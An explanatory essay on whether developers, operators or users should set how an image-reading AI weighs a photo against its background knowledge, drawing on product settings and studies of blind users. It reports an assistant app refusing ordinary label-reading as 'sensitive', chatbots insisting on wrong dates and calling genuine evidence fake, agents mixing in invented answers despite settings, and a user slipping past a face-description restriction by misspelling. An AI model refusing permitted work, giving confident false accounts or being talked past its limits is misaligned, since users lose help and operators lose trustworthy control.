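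Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, has not yet shaped a model. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document is intended to guide development from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, sees it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026) quotes its guiding idea, that "people matter more than AI".

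THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) lists some of the firm requirements, including that models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements govern what a model does but don't cover whether it should believe a scan.

A rule fixed by developers would be uniform only among each developer's customers. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the draft binds Microsoft's own models but not the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Two hospitals could therefore buy scan readers that both run on Microsoft's computers but come under different rules.

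### Knowledge that goes out of date

A developer that fixes the balance between images and background knowledge is also relying on knowledge that can go out of date. People may use a model for years after its training ends, while officeholders, logos and team shirts change. If Adidas added a fourth stripe to its logo, a model trained before the change might report three stripes in a genuine photograph, as the models Vo and colleagues tested did with altered images.

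The best-known failures of this kind concern the date. In February 2023, someone asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where to see *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in cinemas two months earlier. The chatbot correctly gave the date as February 12, 2023, then said that the film's release in December 2022 was still about ten months away. When the user objected, it insisted that the year was 2022. Within days, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges after finding that long ones could confuse the model. The limit shortened such arguments but did not correct the model's outdated assumptions about the date.

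In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who co-founded OpenAI, described trying Google's Gemini 3 shortly before its release. The model's training data stopped at around the end of 2024, and it denied that the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images as proof, it replied that he had faked them and pointed out supposed signs that an AI had made them. Like a good photo checker looking at Zidane's blue shirt, the model rejected the images because they contradicted something it treated as well established, but these images were genuine and its information was out of date.

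Karpathy then realized that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date, accepted it and apologized. Nobody had changed the weight it gave to images. The new evidence was probably more persuasive because the model had fetched it, whereas a user could have forged the articles and pictures. That distinction is sensible, and a developer can build it in, but in this case the correction depended on a user who could turn on the search tool.

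Developers can reply that they should leave such a switch on by default. Microsoft says that Copilot, where appropriate, aligns its responses with web search results and links to the pages so that users can check them. But the Bing chatbot could also search the web and still argued about the year, so access to current information helps only if the model relies on it.

A model is always used after its training ends, so a well-calibrated one should assume by default that the date is later than anything it learned about. It should also be less sure of its beliefs about presidents and shirts than of its belief that horses have four legs. Only the developer can teach it this on a large scale, through training.

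Between releases, though, someone other than the developer has to tell the model what has changed. An operator can put today's date or a company's new logo in the system prompt. This adds information without changing how the model weighs it, so a developer could fix the weighing and still let operators correct outdated facts. If the developer prevented such corrections, every product would have to rely on the model's outdated knowledge until the next release.

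### One rule for hundreds of millions of people

OpenAI's 2025 text describes its models as interacting with hundreds of millions of users. If one company fixed the balance for all of them, a mistake in its rule would push all their answers in the same direction. Suppose two scan readers each miss 10% of fused kidneys. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same kidney only 1% of the time, so a second opinion is valuable. If both run on the same model with the same fixed balance, they may miss nearly the same 10%, and the second opinion would add confidence but catch few additional errors.

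A more political worry is that the rule also determines which pictures an AI accepts as real. Suppose a government denies that its police fired on a crowd, and most of what a model learned about the event repeats the denial. A genuine photograph of the shooting would contradict a strong learned prior. If the developer's rule favors the prior, people all over the world who ask about the photograph will hear that it is probably fake. The developer may not intend this, but a government that did would have to pressure only one company. The danger can also come from inside the company. In May 2025, an unauthorized change to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok altered its answers.

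Always favoring the photograph would not solve this problem, because the same government could circulate a forged picture of an attack on its police. Either way, the company would decide how much proof witnesses need before an AI believes them. Users who disagreed could switch to another company's model, but only if they noticed that the answer was wrong.

OpenAI describes a related danger in a March 2026 post. It doesn't train its models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It contrasts such value judgments with subjects like mathematics, which have objective standards of success and where a more intelligent model often needs fewer rules. The photograph of the shooting falls between the two. Whether the police fired is a matter of fact,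 but nobody can check the answer as they can check a sum, and powerful people have an interest in disputing it.

Developers' best reply is to combine hard limits with defaults, as OpenAI's rules do. A developer could forbid a model to report that a picture shows something when its own reading of the picture contradicts that, and require it to disclose any conflict it has detected when someone asks. Operators and users could then change the defaults for how the model interprets ambiguous questions and how often it mentions doubts unprompted. OpenAI has not proposed such limits for images, but they would fit its approach.

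This would reduce the developer's power considerably, because it would no longer choose between the image and background knowledge in every product. The developer would still set the floor and could move it. OpenAI takes public feedback on its Spec, and Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on the draft code, but at OpenAI the company's own staff give final approval. The rule on side effects changed from a hard limit to an adjustable default in a single revision.

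A floor would also leave some of the hardest decisions to other people. It would stop a software firm from setting its scan reader to enter "two" kidneys when the model had clearly detected a single fused one, but others would still have to decide how sure the model must be before it enters "one".

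## The case for operators setting the balance

The right confidence threshold for a scan reader to enter "one" depends partly on where people use it. Unlike developers, operators know how common the unusual case is among their own pictures and how serious each kind of mistake is. The case for giving them control rests mostly on probability theory and on controls that companies already sell for documents.

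### A returns desk

Suppose an online shop gives refunds only for undamaged goods. Customers upload a photo of the item they are returning, and a vision-language model checks it for damage. Damaged items were rare in the model's training images, so it starts with odds of 1 damaged item to 1,000 undamaged ones. One customer's photo of a kettle shows a line that could be a crack or a reflection. Such a line is 50 times as likely to appear if the kettle is damaged as if it is not. Multiplying the starting odds by 50 gives 1 to 20, or about a 5% chance of damage, so the model reports that the kettle is undamaged.

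But returned goods are damaged far more often than goods in general. The shop's staff have opened thousands of these parcels and know that one item in five is damaged, which is odds of 1 to 4. Starting from those odds, the same photo raises the odds of damage to 50 to 4, or a 93% chance.

The developer could not have built the shop's odds into the model. Those odds would be badly wrong for the shop's own warehouse, which might use the same model to check new stock, and they may change after Christmas.

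An operator that can't tell the model its damage rate might increase the weight on the image instead. To raise the kettle's chance of damage from 5% to 93%, it would have to multiply the weight by about 2.4. If another customer then sends a blurrier photo that favors damage by only 5 to 1, the chance of damage is 56% on the shop's real odds, but the model would put it at 5%, even with the extra weight, because it still starts from the learned odds. The weight that corrects the first estimate therefore leaves the second far too low. Knowing the local damage rate gives an operator a strong claim to set the model's starting odds, but little claim to change how much a photo counts.

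The shop could state its damage rate in the system prompt. It could also correct the model's answer afterwards with a short program that converts the reported 5% to odds of about 1 to 20 and multiplies them by 250, the ratio of the shop's odds of damage to the odds the model learned. This correction only works if the shop knows the learned odds, which Vankadaru and DuTell couldn't measure through the commercial interfaces.

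The shop also has to get its own rate right. If only one return in a hundred were damaged, the kettle's true chance of damage would be 34%, but a shop that had told the model "one in five" would still get an answer of 93%. A busy shop can check its rate by having staff inspect a few hundred parcels. But a clinic that scans 2,000 people a year can expect to see only about four horseshoe kidneys, too few to estimate the rate well or to test whether its scan reader catches them. It would have to rely on larger medical studies and the developer's tests. The operator's advantage is therefore greatest when the unusual case is fairly common on its own site.

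### When to raise the alarm

The shop still has to decide how likely damage must be before the model flags an item. Let p be the chance of damage, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the item costs (1 − p) × F on average, because the flag is wasted whenever the item is sound. Letting it through costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

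flag when p > F / (F + M)

At this desk, a flagged parcel goes to a clerk, whose time costs $6. If the desk misses a damaged kettle, the shop sells it to someone else and pays $30 to replace it. The desk should flag a parcel when the chance of damage is above 6 / 36, or 17%, so it should flag the kettle at 93% but let it through at 5%. Among 1,000 photos like this one, about 926 would show damaged goods. Letting all 1,000 parcels through would cost the shop about $27,800, while flagging them all would waste about $440 of the clerk's time on the sound ones.

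The damage rate and the costs together determine how convincing a photo has to be. With the model's learned odds, a photo would have to favor damage by more than 200 to 1 to justify a flag. With the shop's odds, 0.8 to 1 is enough. One return in five is damaged, and 20% is already above the 17% threshold, so the desk should flag an item even if its photo slightly favors soundness. The clerk should skip an inspection only when the photo is strong enough evidence that the item is sound.

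Now suppose the shop changes its flags so that they refuse refunds automatically. The shop depends on regular customers and estimates that wrongly refusing one costs $600 in lost business. The threshold rises to 600 / 630, or 95%, so the same photo, with its 93% chance of damage, no longer justifies a flag. A hospital's threshold might be much lower. If missing a fused kidney before surgery is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary second look, the scan reader should ask for a second look whenever the chance of a fused kidney is above 1%.

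A developer can't choose one threshold for all these uses because it doesn't know what a flag will trigger, but it can give operators a probability. Each operator can then apply the cost rule itself without changing the probability. If the model replies only "damaged" or "sound", it has already applied a threshold the operator can't see.

### One article, two questions

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, studied conflicts between a text passage in the prompt and what a language model learned in training. They write that the best degree of reliance on the passage "depends highly on the use case", and that people should therefore be able to specify it.

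In their example, someone gives a model a newspaper opinion article and asks for its main argument. The model should rely heavily on the article. When the person then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model should draw more on what it already knows about the issue, since an opinion piece can present misleading claims as established fact.

The example is a good argument for making the balance adjustable, but a weaker one for letting operators adjust it. Both questions come from the same user in the same product, so no single setting chosen by the operator would suit both. Minder and colleagues found a control inside several language models that switches between the two sources, but they don't say who should set it.

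Their wider list of uses gives operators a stronger case. A model that looks up documents should usually trust them over its own outdated knowledge, whereas a model exposed to misinformation or irrelevant text should sometimes disregard what it reads. Those needs depend more on the product than on the individual question. Similarly, with images, an invoice reader should report the price printed on the page even if it looks absurdly high, but a newspaper's photo checker should doubt Zidane's blue shirt.

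### Switches for documents

Operators already have a similar control. Several companies that sell text assistants let a business decide whether the assistant can answer from its training or only from documents the business supplies.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets businesses build their own assistants, called agents. A business connects its files, websites or databases, and a setting called "Use general knowledge" controls whether the agent can also use what its model learned in training. Microsoft says that with the setting on, an agent draws on both and turns to general knowledge when the business's sources have no answer. In the training unit *Add knowledge to an agent*, Microsoft tells businesses to turn the setting off if they need answers based only on the information they supplied. Microsoft thus leaves the choice to the operator, for much the same reason that Minder and colleagues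 give.

Microsoft has since renamed the setting "Allow ungrounded responses", which describes it more accurately. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *Tried Generating Insights from Aggregated Numbers* (Keima, 2026), an agent with the setting off blocks any response it produced without consulting a knowledge source or tool. To test this, Keima built an agent with no documents, tools or web search and asked it for the tallest mountain in Japan. The agent replied that it didn't understand the question when the setting was off, and answered "Mt. Fuji" when it was on.

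So the setting checks whether the agent looked something up, not whether the answer came from what it found. An agent could search a shop's returns policy, find half an answer and supply the rest from its training without triggering the block. The check can also block well-founded answers. In another test, Keima typed three companies' financial figures into a message and asked the agent to comment on them. The setting had to stay on, because with it off the agent would have blocked a reply based only on the conversation.

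Amazon Q Business, an assistant that answers employees' questions from company data, divides the choice between the operator and the user. AWS's *Using global controls in Amazon Q Business* describes two settings. The first controls what happens when the company's data contain no answer. By default the assistant keeps to company data, but the administrator can let it fall back on the model's own knowledge. The second setting lets employees turn the company data off and put questions straight to the model. AWS has enabled this second setting by default in every new installation since October 31, 2024, so an administrator who keeps the assistant to company data could easily miss that employees can bypass that limit.

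The employees' switch works even if the administrator has not allowed the fallback. Under the default settings, the assistant won't fill a gap in the company's data from its own knowledge, but any employee can flip the switch and get an answer that comes entirely from that knowledge. An administrator who wants answers only from company data has to keep the fallback off and remove the switch. With the fallback on and the switch removed, employees get company data where it exists and the model's knowledge where it doesn't, and they can't choose between the two.

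Administrators can also write rules for particular topics that override the general settings. A shop could do the same for images, with one set of starting odds for returns and another for new stock.

Other products offer weaker versions. Agent Builder, a simpler Microsoft tool, has a switch labeled "Only use specified sources", which makes an agent answer factual queries from the sources its builder chose. Microsoft says Agent Builder can't block general knowledge altogether, and it refers businesses that need stricter control to Copilot Studio. Programmers who define an agent in code can use the "discourage_model_knowledge" option, which is off by default. Microsoft lists it among the settings that add special instructions to the prompt, so it appears to add a standard request to the model.

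The same code lets the agent's builder list which sources users can turn off, such as web search or company files. The operator can therefore give users part of its control. Microsoft also planned to let users of Copilot Chat, its general assistant, directly limit answers to sources they selected (*Content Sources in Copilot Chat*, 2025), but it canceled the plan in September 2026.

An operator can also lose its settings when a supplier changes its products. AWS closed Amazon Q Business to new customers on July 31, 2026. It still supports existing customers but recommends that they move to a newer product, Amazon Quick. According to AWS's *Amazon Q Business availability change*, when a company connects its existing document collection to Quick, the settings that governed the old assistant's answers don't transfer, and the company has to recreate them with Quick's options. A company that had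 restricted its assistant to approved documents could lose that restriction in the move, and employees might not notice, since the documents would still be there.

### From documents to photographs

The fallback settings mainly cover cases where the documents have no answer but the model's training does. When an image conflicts with background knowledge, both supply an answer. A photo of a kettle nearly always suggests something about the kettle's condition, so a rule that used background knowledge only when the photo suggested nothing would follow the photo almost every time, even if it was forged.

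Forbidding background knowledge altogether makes even less sense for photos. A model needs what it learned in training to tell a crack from a reflection, or a kidney from a liver. An operator might reasonably want its model to ignore how rare cracked kettles are in general but still use what it learned about how cracks look. The operator can do this by stating a damage rate, but not with a switch that turns all background knowledge on or off.

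Some of the document controls already partly apply to pictures. Copilot Studio doesn't accept image files as knowledge sources, according to its training unit, but Microsoft says agents can search images and diagrams inside other files. A manufacturer could therefore switch off general knowledge and have an agent answer from a wiring diagram in a manual. But if Copilot Studio treats a photo attached to a message as it treated Keima's typed figures, the same setting would block an answer taken directly from the photo.

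Amazon Q Business can compare an answer with the company's data and correct statements that the data don't support. This check is off by default, and an administrator who turns it on loses the feature that automatically routes requests to the right tool. AWS says the check doesn't cover answers drawn from transcripts of images, so it wouldn't catch the assistant misreporting what a picture showed.

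### When general knowledge gets through

An operator can set a control correctly and still not get the behavior it asked for. A Microsoft support note describes a customer who turned off general knowledge in Copilot Studio and found that the agent still mixed it into answers. Microsoft suggests that the model may not keep its sources apart, or that the setting may not work as intended. It advises confirming that the setting is off, checking the agent's sources and logs, and watching for questions that trigger the problem. The documentation that Keima quotes states more directly that turning the setting off "doesn't guarantee that the agent never uses general knowledge".

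Limits on which documents an agent uses can also be less strict than they sound. In *Generative answers node "Search only selected sources" still uses unselected sources*, Wong (2025) complained that an agent told to search only certain company documents was using others. A Microsoft moderator replied that this was by design, because the option prioritizes the selected documents but doesn't exclude the others.

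Atlassian, which makes software for customer support teams, has had similar complaints. Its *AI Agent responses occasionally include hallucinations or assumptions* records that "on rare occasions" the agent adds details that the connected documents don't contain. But one customer, which provides legal information, wrote that the agent regularly invented plausible legal advice, and threatened to remove it from its website. An Atlassian employee replied in May 2026 that the agent is designed not to guess.

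Complaints and support notes can't show how often this happens, and some of the invented details may not come from the model's training. But the complaints and notes do show that operators should test a setting before relying on it. The returns desk could run the model on a few hundred photos of items that its staff have already inspected and compare the model's answers with theirs. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

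The failures aren't a good reason for developers to take the choice away from operators, because if a model can't keep what it reads apart from what it learned, it would have the same problem with a balance fixed by the developer. When mistakes are expensive, though, operators have reason not to rely on the model alone. For example, the shop's own software could send every flagged refund to a clerk, whatever the model wrote.

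### Whose costs count

The cost rule gives the best decision for whoever supplies the costs, and an operator will supply its own. Suppose a shop at a holiday resort rarely sees the same customer twice. It refuses refunds automatically and puts the cost of a wrongful refusal at $6, the cost of answering one complaint. A miss still costs $30, so the shop's threshold is 17%, and it would refuse a customer even when it estimated an 80% chance that the kettle was sound.

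The customer in that case loses an $80 refund. Adding that loss to the cost of a false alarm raises the threshold to 86 / 116, or 74%. The shop's calculation is correct on its own figures, but it leaves out the customer, who bears most of the harm. Patients are in a similar position if a clinic counts the price of extra scans more carefully than the harm from a missed diagnosis.

Operators can answer that they have more reason than a developer to care about their customers. They deal with the complaints, and regular customers can leave. Hospitals also have professional duties to their patients. These pressures are real, but they are weakest where people can't tell that the AI made a mistake or have nowhere else to go. A dishonest operator could even choose its settings to mislead people.

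Telling users which source an answer came from would help somewhat. AWS advises businesses to have an assistant admit to "working from general knowledge rather than current data" when it can't retrieve the data it needs. The returns desk could tell customers that it had judged a photo partly by how often returned goods are damaged. But an operator that profits from wrongful refusals has little reason to disclose this.

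It therefore matters which part of the decision the operator controls. If the resort shop can change only the threshold, its model still reports a 20% chance of damage, and the shop has to defend refusing a refund on that basis. If the shop can also increase the weight on the image until the model reports "damaged", the customer receives a false statement about the kettle and may believe it. A shop could also inflate the starting odds to make the model report more damage than there is. A developer could let operators set their own thresholds but require them to support any change in the starting odds with a count of inspected items.

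## The case for users choosing, and what blind users need

Users who choose for themselves will consider their own losses, which an operator can ignore. They also usually know why they are asking about a photo and what harm a wrong answer would do, and both can change from one photo to the next. The case for user control is strongest for blind and low-vision people who use AI to find out what is in front of their camera, because they ask such questions many times a day and can't easily check the picture themselves.

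In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied 20 blind and low-vision people and recommended that apps let users adjust the AI's behavior, for instance by choosing more detail for some tasks than for others. They don't discuss how the AI should weigh an image against its background knowledge, so the argument here extends theirs.

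### A packet of tablets and a can of soup

Suppose a blind woman photographs a packet of tablets and asks for the dose. The photo is blurred, and the model estimates a 75% chance that the tablets are 100 mg, partly because most packets of that drug contain 100 mg tablets. She then photographs a can that is half out of the frame, and the model estimates a 75% chance that it is tomato soup. She would probably want to hear "I can't read the dose" about the tablets and "probably tomato soup" about the can.

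Her threshold depends on her costs, as the returns desk's did. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and N the cost of getting no answer and having to try again. She is better off with a guess when (1 − p) × W is less than N, or

p > 1 − N / W

Suppose taking another photo takes her three minutes. If opening the wrong can wastes ten minutes, she should want a guess whenever the model is more than 70% sure. If taking the wrong dose would be as bad as losing 3,000 minutes, she should want a guess only when the model is more than 99.9% sure. The model is equally sure about both photos, so no single threshold chosen by a developer or an app maker would suit her.

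She also has information about her own cupboard that the model lacks. If she only buys tomato and mushroom soup, a poor photo may be enough to tell them apart. One blind person discovered an error because an AI tool named a medicine they knew they had never had. Users have local knowledge about their homes, just as the returns desk has about its parcels.

### What the services let people adjust

In March 2025, Garg, Morgan and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images (*It's trained by non-disabled people*, 2025). To identify products, 77% used Be My AI, the description tool in the Be My Eyes app, and 70% used Microsoft's Seeing AI. About half used the descriptions built into a screen reader, software that reads a phone or computer screen aloud, and 29% used camera-equipped Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

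The glasses show why an operator may not know what its users need. They are a general consumer product, but an optometrist near Manchester says most people who buy them from him have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. According to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), one customer who can barely read has them read aloud letters, labels and the small print on packets of tablets. One shop's customers may not be typical, but if a company set the balance between sight and background knowledge to suit sightseers, the same setting would apply when that man checks his tablets.

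Most of the controls in these services help with taking the photo or hearing the answer. Seeing AI beeps to help users get an object or barcode into view. Be My AI lets users ask follow-up questions, including whether the object is centered and in focus, and they can call a volunteer instead. In February 2025, Be My Eyes announced an update that added choices about personal data (Be My Eyes, 2025). The update also lets users have answers read aloud without a screen reader and save photos with their descriptions, according to Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Winter Update Brings New Features*.

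None of these controls directly sets how readily the AI fills in what it can't see. Garg and colleagues note that most platforms also do little to help blind users understand errors, such as giving a confidence level or several likely descriptions. Users mainly have to control guessing by how they word their questions.

Wording can have unexpected effects. *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025) reports that two models, when asked to describe a chart for someone who was blind, both left out significant information. The models explained that good alt text, the description attached to an image on a web page, should be brief, although nobody had asked for alt text. A user who mentions being blind to get a fuller answer may therefore get a shorter one. Careless wording can also lead a model to agree with something the picture contradicts.

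Long answers can be just as unhelpful. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users lengthy answers instead of the specific detail they wanted. People also differ in how much they want to ask. In the study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, a man who made clay sculptures asked 65 questions in two weeks, many of them about how his work would look to a sighted person. Another participant asked only 12 and preferred apps that needed less prompting, writing that getting all the information felt "like pulling teeth".

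### How often the answers are wrong

Blind users like these tools. When the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed people in autumn 2024, all but one of the 76 users who gave an opinion of Be My AI were positive about it. But people who can't see the photo may be pleased with a wrong answer, so researchers have to check the answers against the photos.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues did this with an app they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to resemble Seeing AI. Their 20 participants used it for two weeks in late 2024 and produced 551 diary entries, each with a photo, a description and any conversation that followed. About 92% of the opening descriptions contained nothing false.

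The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Of 549 questions answerable from the photos, it answered 57% correctly and in full. Another 22% of the answers contained something false, and the app declined to answer 11%. Questions about text were the most common, and 35% of the answers to them contained an error. The errors were often small and plausible, such as a wrong cooking time or 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average.

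The app also refused the wrong questions. It declined 28 questions about text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive. It read one man a letter with his salary details but refused to read similar personal details to someone else. When text was unreadable, it still tried to answer and sounded confident. Someone who wants a strict reading of a label needs the AI to read whatever is legible and say when it can't make out the rest.

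Participants asked for something close to this. One wanted the app to say that it couldn't be too sure and then give its best guess. Another disliked refusals and wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and probably misread fewer labels, but their remaining errors may be no easier to notice.

### Blurred and badly framed photos

Garg and colleagues asked people what was hardest about getting a description, and two-thirds of those who answered said taking a good photo. The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 photos blind people had taken of household products. They included only products they could identify themselves, and counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

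GPT-4.1 was right on 98.5% of the 729 clear photos and 74.9% of the 1,130 photos with problems such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.7% to 71.7%, and Meta's Llama 3.2 from 86.1% to 44.1%. More than half of the poor photos had several problems at once, and GPT-4.1 was right on 69.4% of those.

Guessing helped with some of these photos. One showed a bag of Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, with parts of both words outside the frame. GPT-4.1 and Gemini correctly filled in the missing letters. A model that reported only the visible letters would have been much less useful to someone doing the laundry.

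Another photo showed part of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, with "Zero" visible but not "Sprite". GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi Zero. Mixing up two sugar-free drinks is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same kind of error can be dangerous. One survey respondent's tool had identified canned pears as canned peaches, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. The opposite mistake could lead her to serve him peaches.

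Vankadaru and DuTell found that blur makes models rely more on their learned prior, and blind people's photos are often blurred. Blind users therefore probably get more answers from the prior than sighted users of the same model. This is an inference, because Garg and colleagues didn't measure what the models would have answered without the photos. Some of the errors don't look like sensible guesses. For example, Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries. The researchers had also told the models to avoid vague language, which may have led them to name a brand when they would otherwise have given an uncertain answer.

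Researchers could test the inference by asking each model, without a photo, which brand a blue 12-pack marked "zero" is likely to be. If the errors on blurred photos matched these answers more often than the errors on clear photos did, background knowledge would be a likely cause.

If the inference is right, a balance a developer had tested on sharp photos would affect blind users differently, giving them more guesses without their asking. Giving the image more weight wouldn't recover the missing detail, and it could make the model overconfident about the marks it could still see. A user who wants a strict reading needs the model to decline when the photo is too unclear, and then help them take a better one. One respondent said of this second step that "you have to tell someone how to fix it", but many tools do it poorly.

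### Checking an answer without seeing the picture

Blind people can check a description by feeling or smelling the object, taking another photo, trying a second app or asking someone sighted. But more than half of Garg and colleagues' respondents said they checked product descriptions with a sighted person "rarely" or less often. Privacy is one likely reason, because asking a sighted helper means giving it up. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% said they would mostly or always use AI alone.

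OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on its first GPT-4 model that accepted images, records that Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on Be My AI for prescriptions or allergens. Two years later, 45% of the survey's respondents still said they would mostly or always use AI alone to read a medicine label. One respondent caught a mistake by calling the pharmacy, but only after taking the tablets for some time and noticing that the course was lasting far too long.

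Trust can also build before it is deserved. One participant in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gradually stopped cross-checking because earlier answers had been right. Another asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mold, and the app said it had none, but a friend who was there saw the mold. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), summing up earlier research, notes that blind users sometimes treat AI as more authoritative than it is.

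Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested whether showing people disagreements between descriptions would help them spot unreliable claims. They gave 15 blind and low-vision people descriptions of nine difficult images, such as a chart, a medicine bottle and an outfit, and asked them to point out unreliable claims. For three images, each person got a single description. For another three, they got a list of nine descriptions, produced by running three models three times each. For the last three, they got a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed, along with a merged description that included the alternatives.

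With a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image. This rose to 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. They rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7 with one description, 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the summary. Eleven of the 15 liked the summary best. Many found the list exhausting because a screen reader presents everything in sequence and they had to remember what came before.

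Most of the extra flags were justified. With the summary and merged description, participants flagged 91 claims that were wrong or speculative and 13 that were sound, compared with 18 and 5 for single descriptions. But nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one, so the increase overstates how much better people became at judging any one description. The images were deliberately difficult, so the trial didn't test whether the same display would make people distrust good descriptions of easy images. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it.

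Comparing models also fails when they make the same mistake. Three of the four models that Garg and colleagues tested called the Sprite Zero a Pepsi product, so a summary would have reported three-to-one support for the wrong brand. If blur makes several models rely on similar priors, their agreement will be most misleading on blurry photos, where users most need a warning.

Hedging can also show doubt, but people judge the wording as well as the facts. In Chen and colleagues' trial, one participant judged a chart description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps", although it had some of the worst factual errors in the study. A hedge helps only if it appears where the model is likely to be wrong. The American Foundation for the Blind found that when GPT-4 misidentified something, it sometimes hedged and sometimes sounded certain. In the chart experiment from *Playing telephone with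 generative models*, Claude listed uncertainties only when asked, and they were about things it had earlier stated with great certainty.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these problems. Participants judge whether an AI has picked the right piece on a board that some of them can't see. In one version, the researchers add a hedge to exactly the wrong answers, which no real product could do because it would have to identify them all first. In another, the hedges depend on the model's own uncertainty. An app could offer this version, but it would be only as good as the model's estimates of its own uncertainty.

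People also differ in how they want uncertainty to be indicated. Chen and colleagues offered four styles. Five participants preferred to know which model each statement came from, four wanted percentages, two wanted phrases such as "well-supported", and four wanted no indicator. No style was the first choice of more than a third of participants, which is good evidence for letting users choose how an app indicates uncertainty.

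### The dispute over faces

Blind users have already fought a developer over what an AI could tell them about a picture. Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI in March 2023 with nearly 200 people, and by September it had 16,000 testers. Many wanted to know what they, their family members and strangers looked like.

OpenAI then restricted the feature by masking faces in the images, and the app stopped describing people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which cites a New York Times report. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4's Facial Recognition Capabilities* reports that Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester who had called the tool "extraordinary", was disappointed to lose information about faces. A user on AppleVis (2023), a forum for blind people who use Apple devices, wrote that descriptions of facial features had returned for a while, then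 disappeared again.

Redmond, who wrote about the dispute at the time, describes heated arguments in Facebook groups and some users who blamed the Be My Eyes app rather than OpenAI, the company behind the model. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes answered that OpenAI's model might blur faces because of legitimate privacy concerns, but said it shared its users' frustration. It wanted the AI to describe faces and left the harder legal question of identifying people for later.

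OpenAI accepted much of this a week later in the system card. It gave privacy, the law and possible bias as reasons for caution, but acknowledged that a sighted person can get the same information by looking around or in a mirror. It also said it was designing ways for Be My AI to describe people without naming them.

The restrictions also covered some guesses from background knowledge. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for what it called ungrounded inferences about people, such as "what job does she have?" A photo rarely shows the answer, so a model that tried to give one would be relying on background knowledge, which may well be a stereotype. A user who asked for informed guesses about everything would therefore have run into a limit set by the developer, though the reasons for that limit don't apply to guesses about things like soup.

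The line between describing and identifying people was still unreliable in later tests. In late 2024, the app used by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' participants repeatedly refused to tell one person about gender or eye color, but told two others what they themselves looked like. Another accidentally got past the restriction by misspelling his request. When Chen and colleagues tried photos of people in 2025, GPT-4o replied that it couldn't help with "identifying or describing people in images". Both studies used the model directly, so they don't show how Be My AI would have responded under its own arrangement with OpenAI.

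The dispute suggests a limit on user control. A blind man who asks how he looks before an interview puts nobody else at risk. If he asks for a stranger's name on a train, the stranger may bear most of the harm. Protecting the stranger is a good reason for developers to restrict identification, but a much weaker reason to keep blind users from hearing what everyone else on the train can see.

Users could protest in 2023 because they noticed the refusals. If a model guessed at medicine labels too readily, its answers would still be fluent, and few people would know they had reason to complain.

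### Settings that people leave alone

Critics of user control can point out that most people never change a default. For example, most workers stay in a pension plan when their employer enrolls them automatically. There seems to be no published count of how many blind users change the settings in description apps. The nearest evidence is about how much effort users make. When Garg and colleagues asked about Seeing AI's framing beeps, 41 people gave an opinion and 21 said they hadn't used them, though some of the 21 may not use the app. Participants in the diary study asked a follow-up question in 68% of their entries, but many held back in public, where talking to a phone felt awkward.

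If few people will search a menu for a setting, whoever chooses the default decides for nearly everyone. The app maker should then prefer a default whose failures users will notice. An app that is too strict says it can't read the label, and the user can ask for a guess, but when an app guesses too freely, the user hears a plausible dose and has no reason to change the setting. This favors strict reading by default for doses, allergens and other details where a mistake could cause harm, with a guess available on request.

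Strict reading would be frustrating, though. In an earlier study that Garg and colleagues cite, only 46% of 265 photos of medicine packages were legible, so a strict app would have rejected more than half. Someone refused that often might switch the app to guessing and forget to switch back before photographing the next packet. A request for a guess should therefore apply to one photo, consistent with OpenAI's rule that models shouldn't treat a single request as a lasting preference.

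A more serious objection is that someone who can't see the picture can't easily tell when a setting is wrong. They could test an app on things they already know, such as ten cans with braille labels. But an app that misread one can in 20 would still get all ten right about 60% of the time. In Garg and colleagues' study, four researchers spent more than three months labeling and checking poor photos, which no individual user could do.

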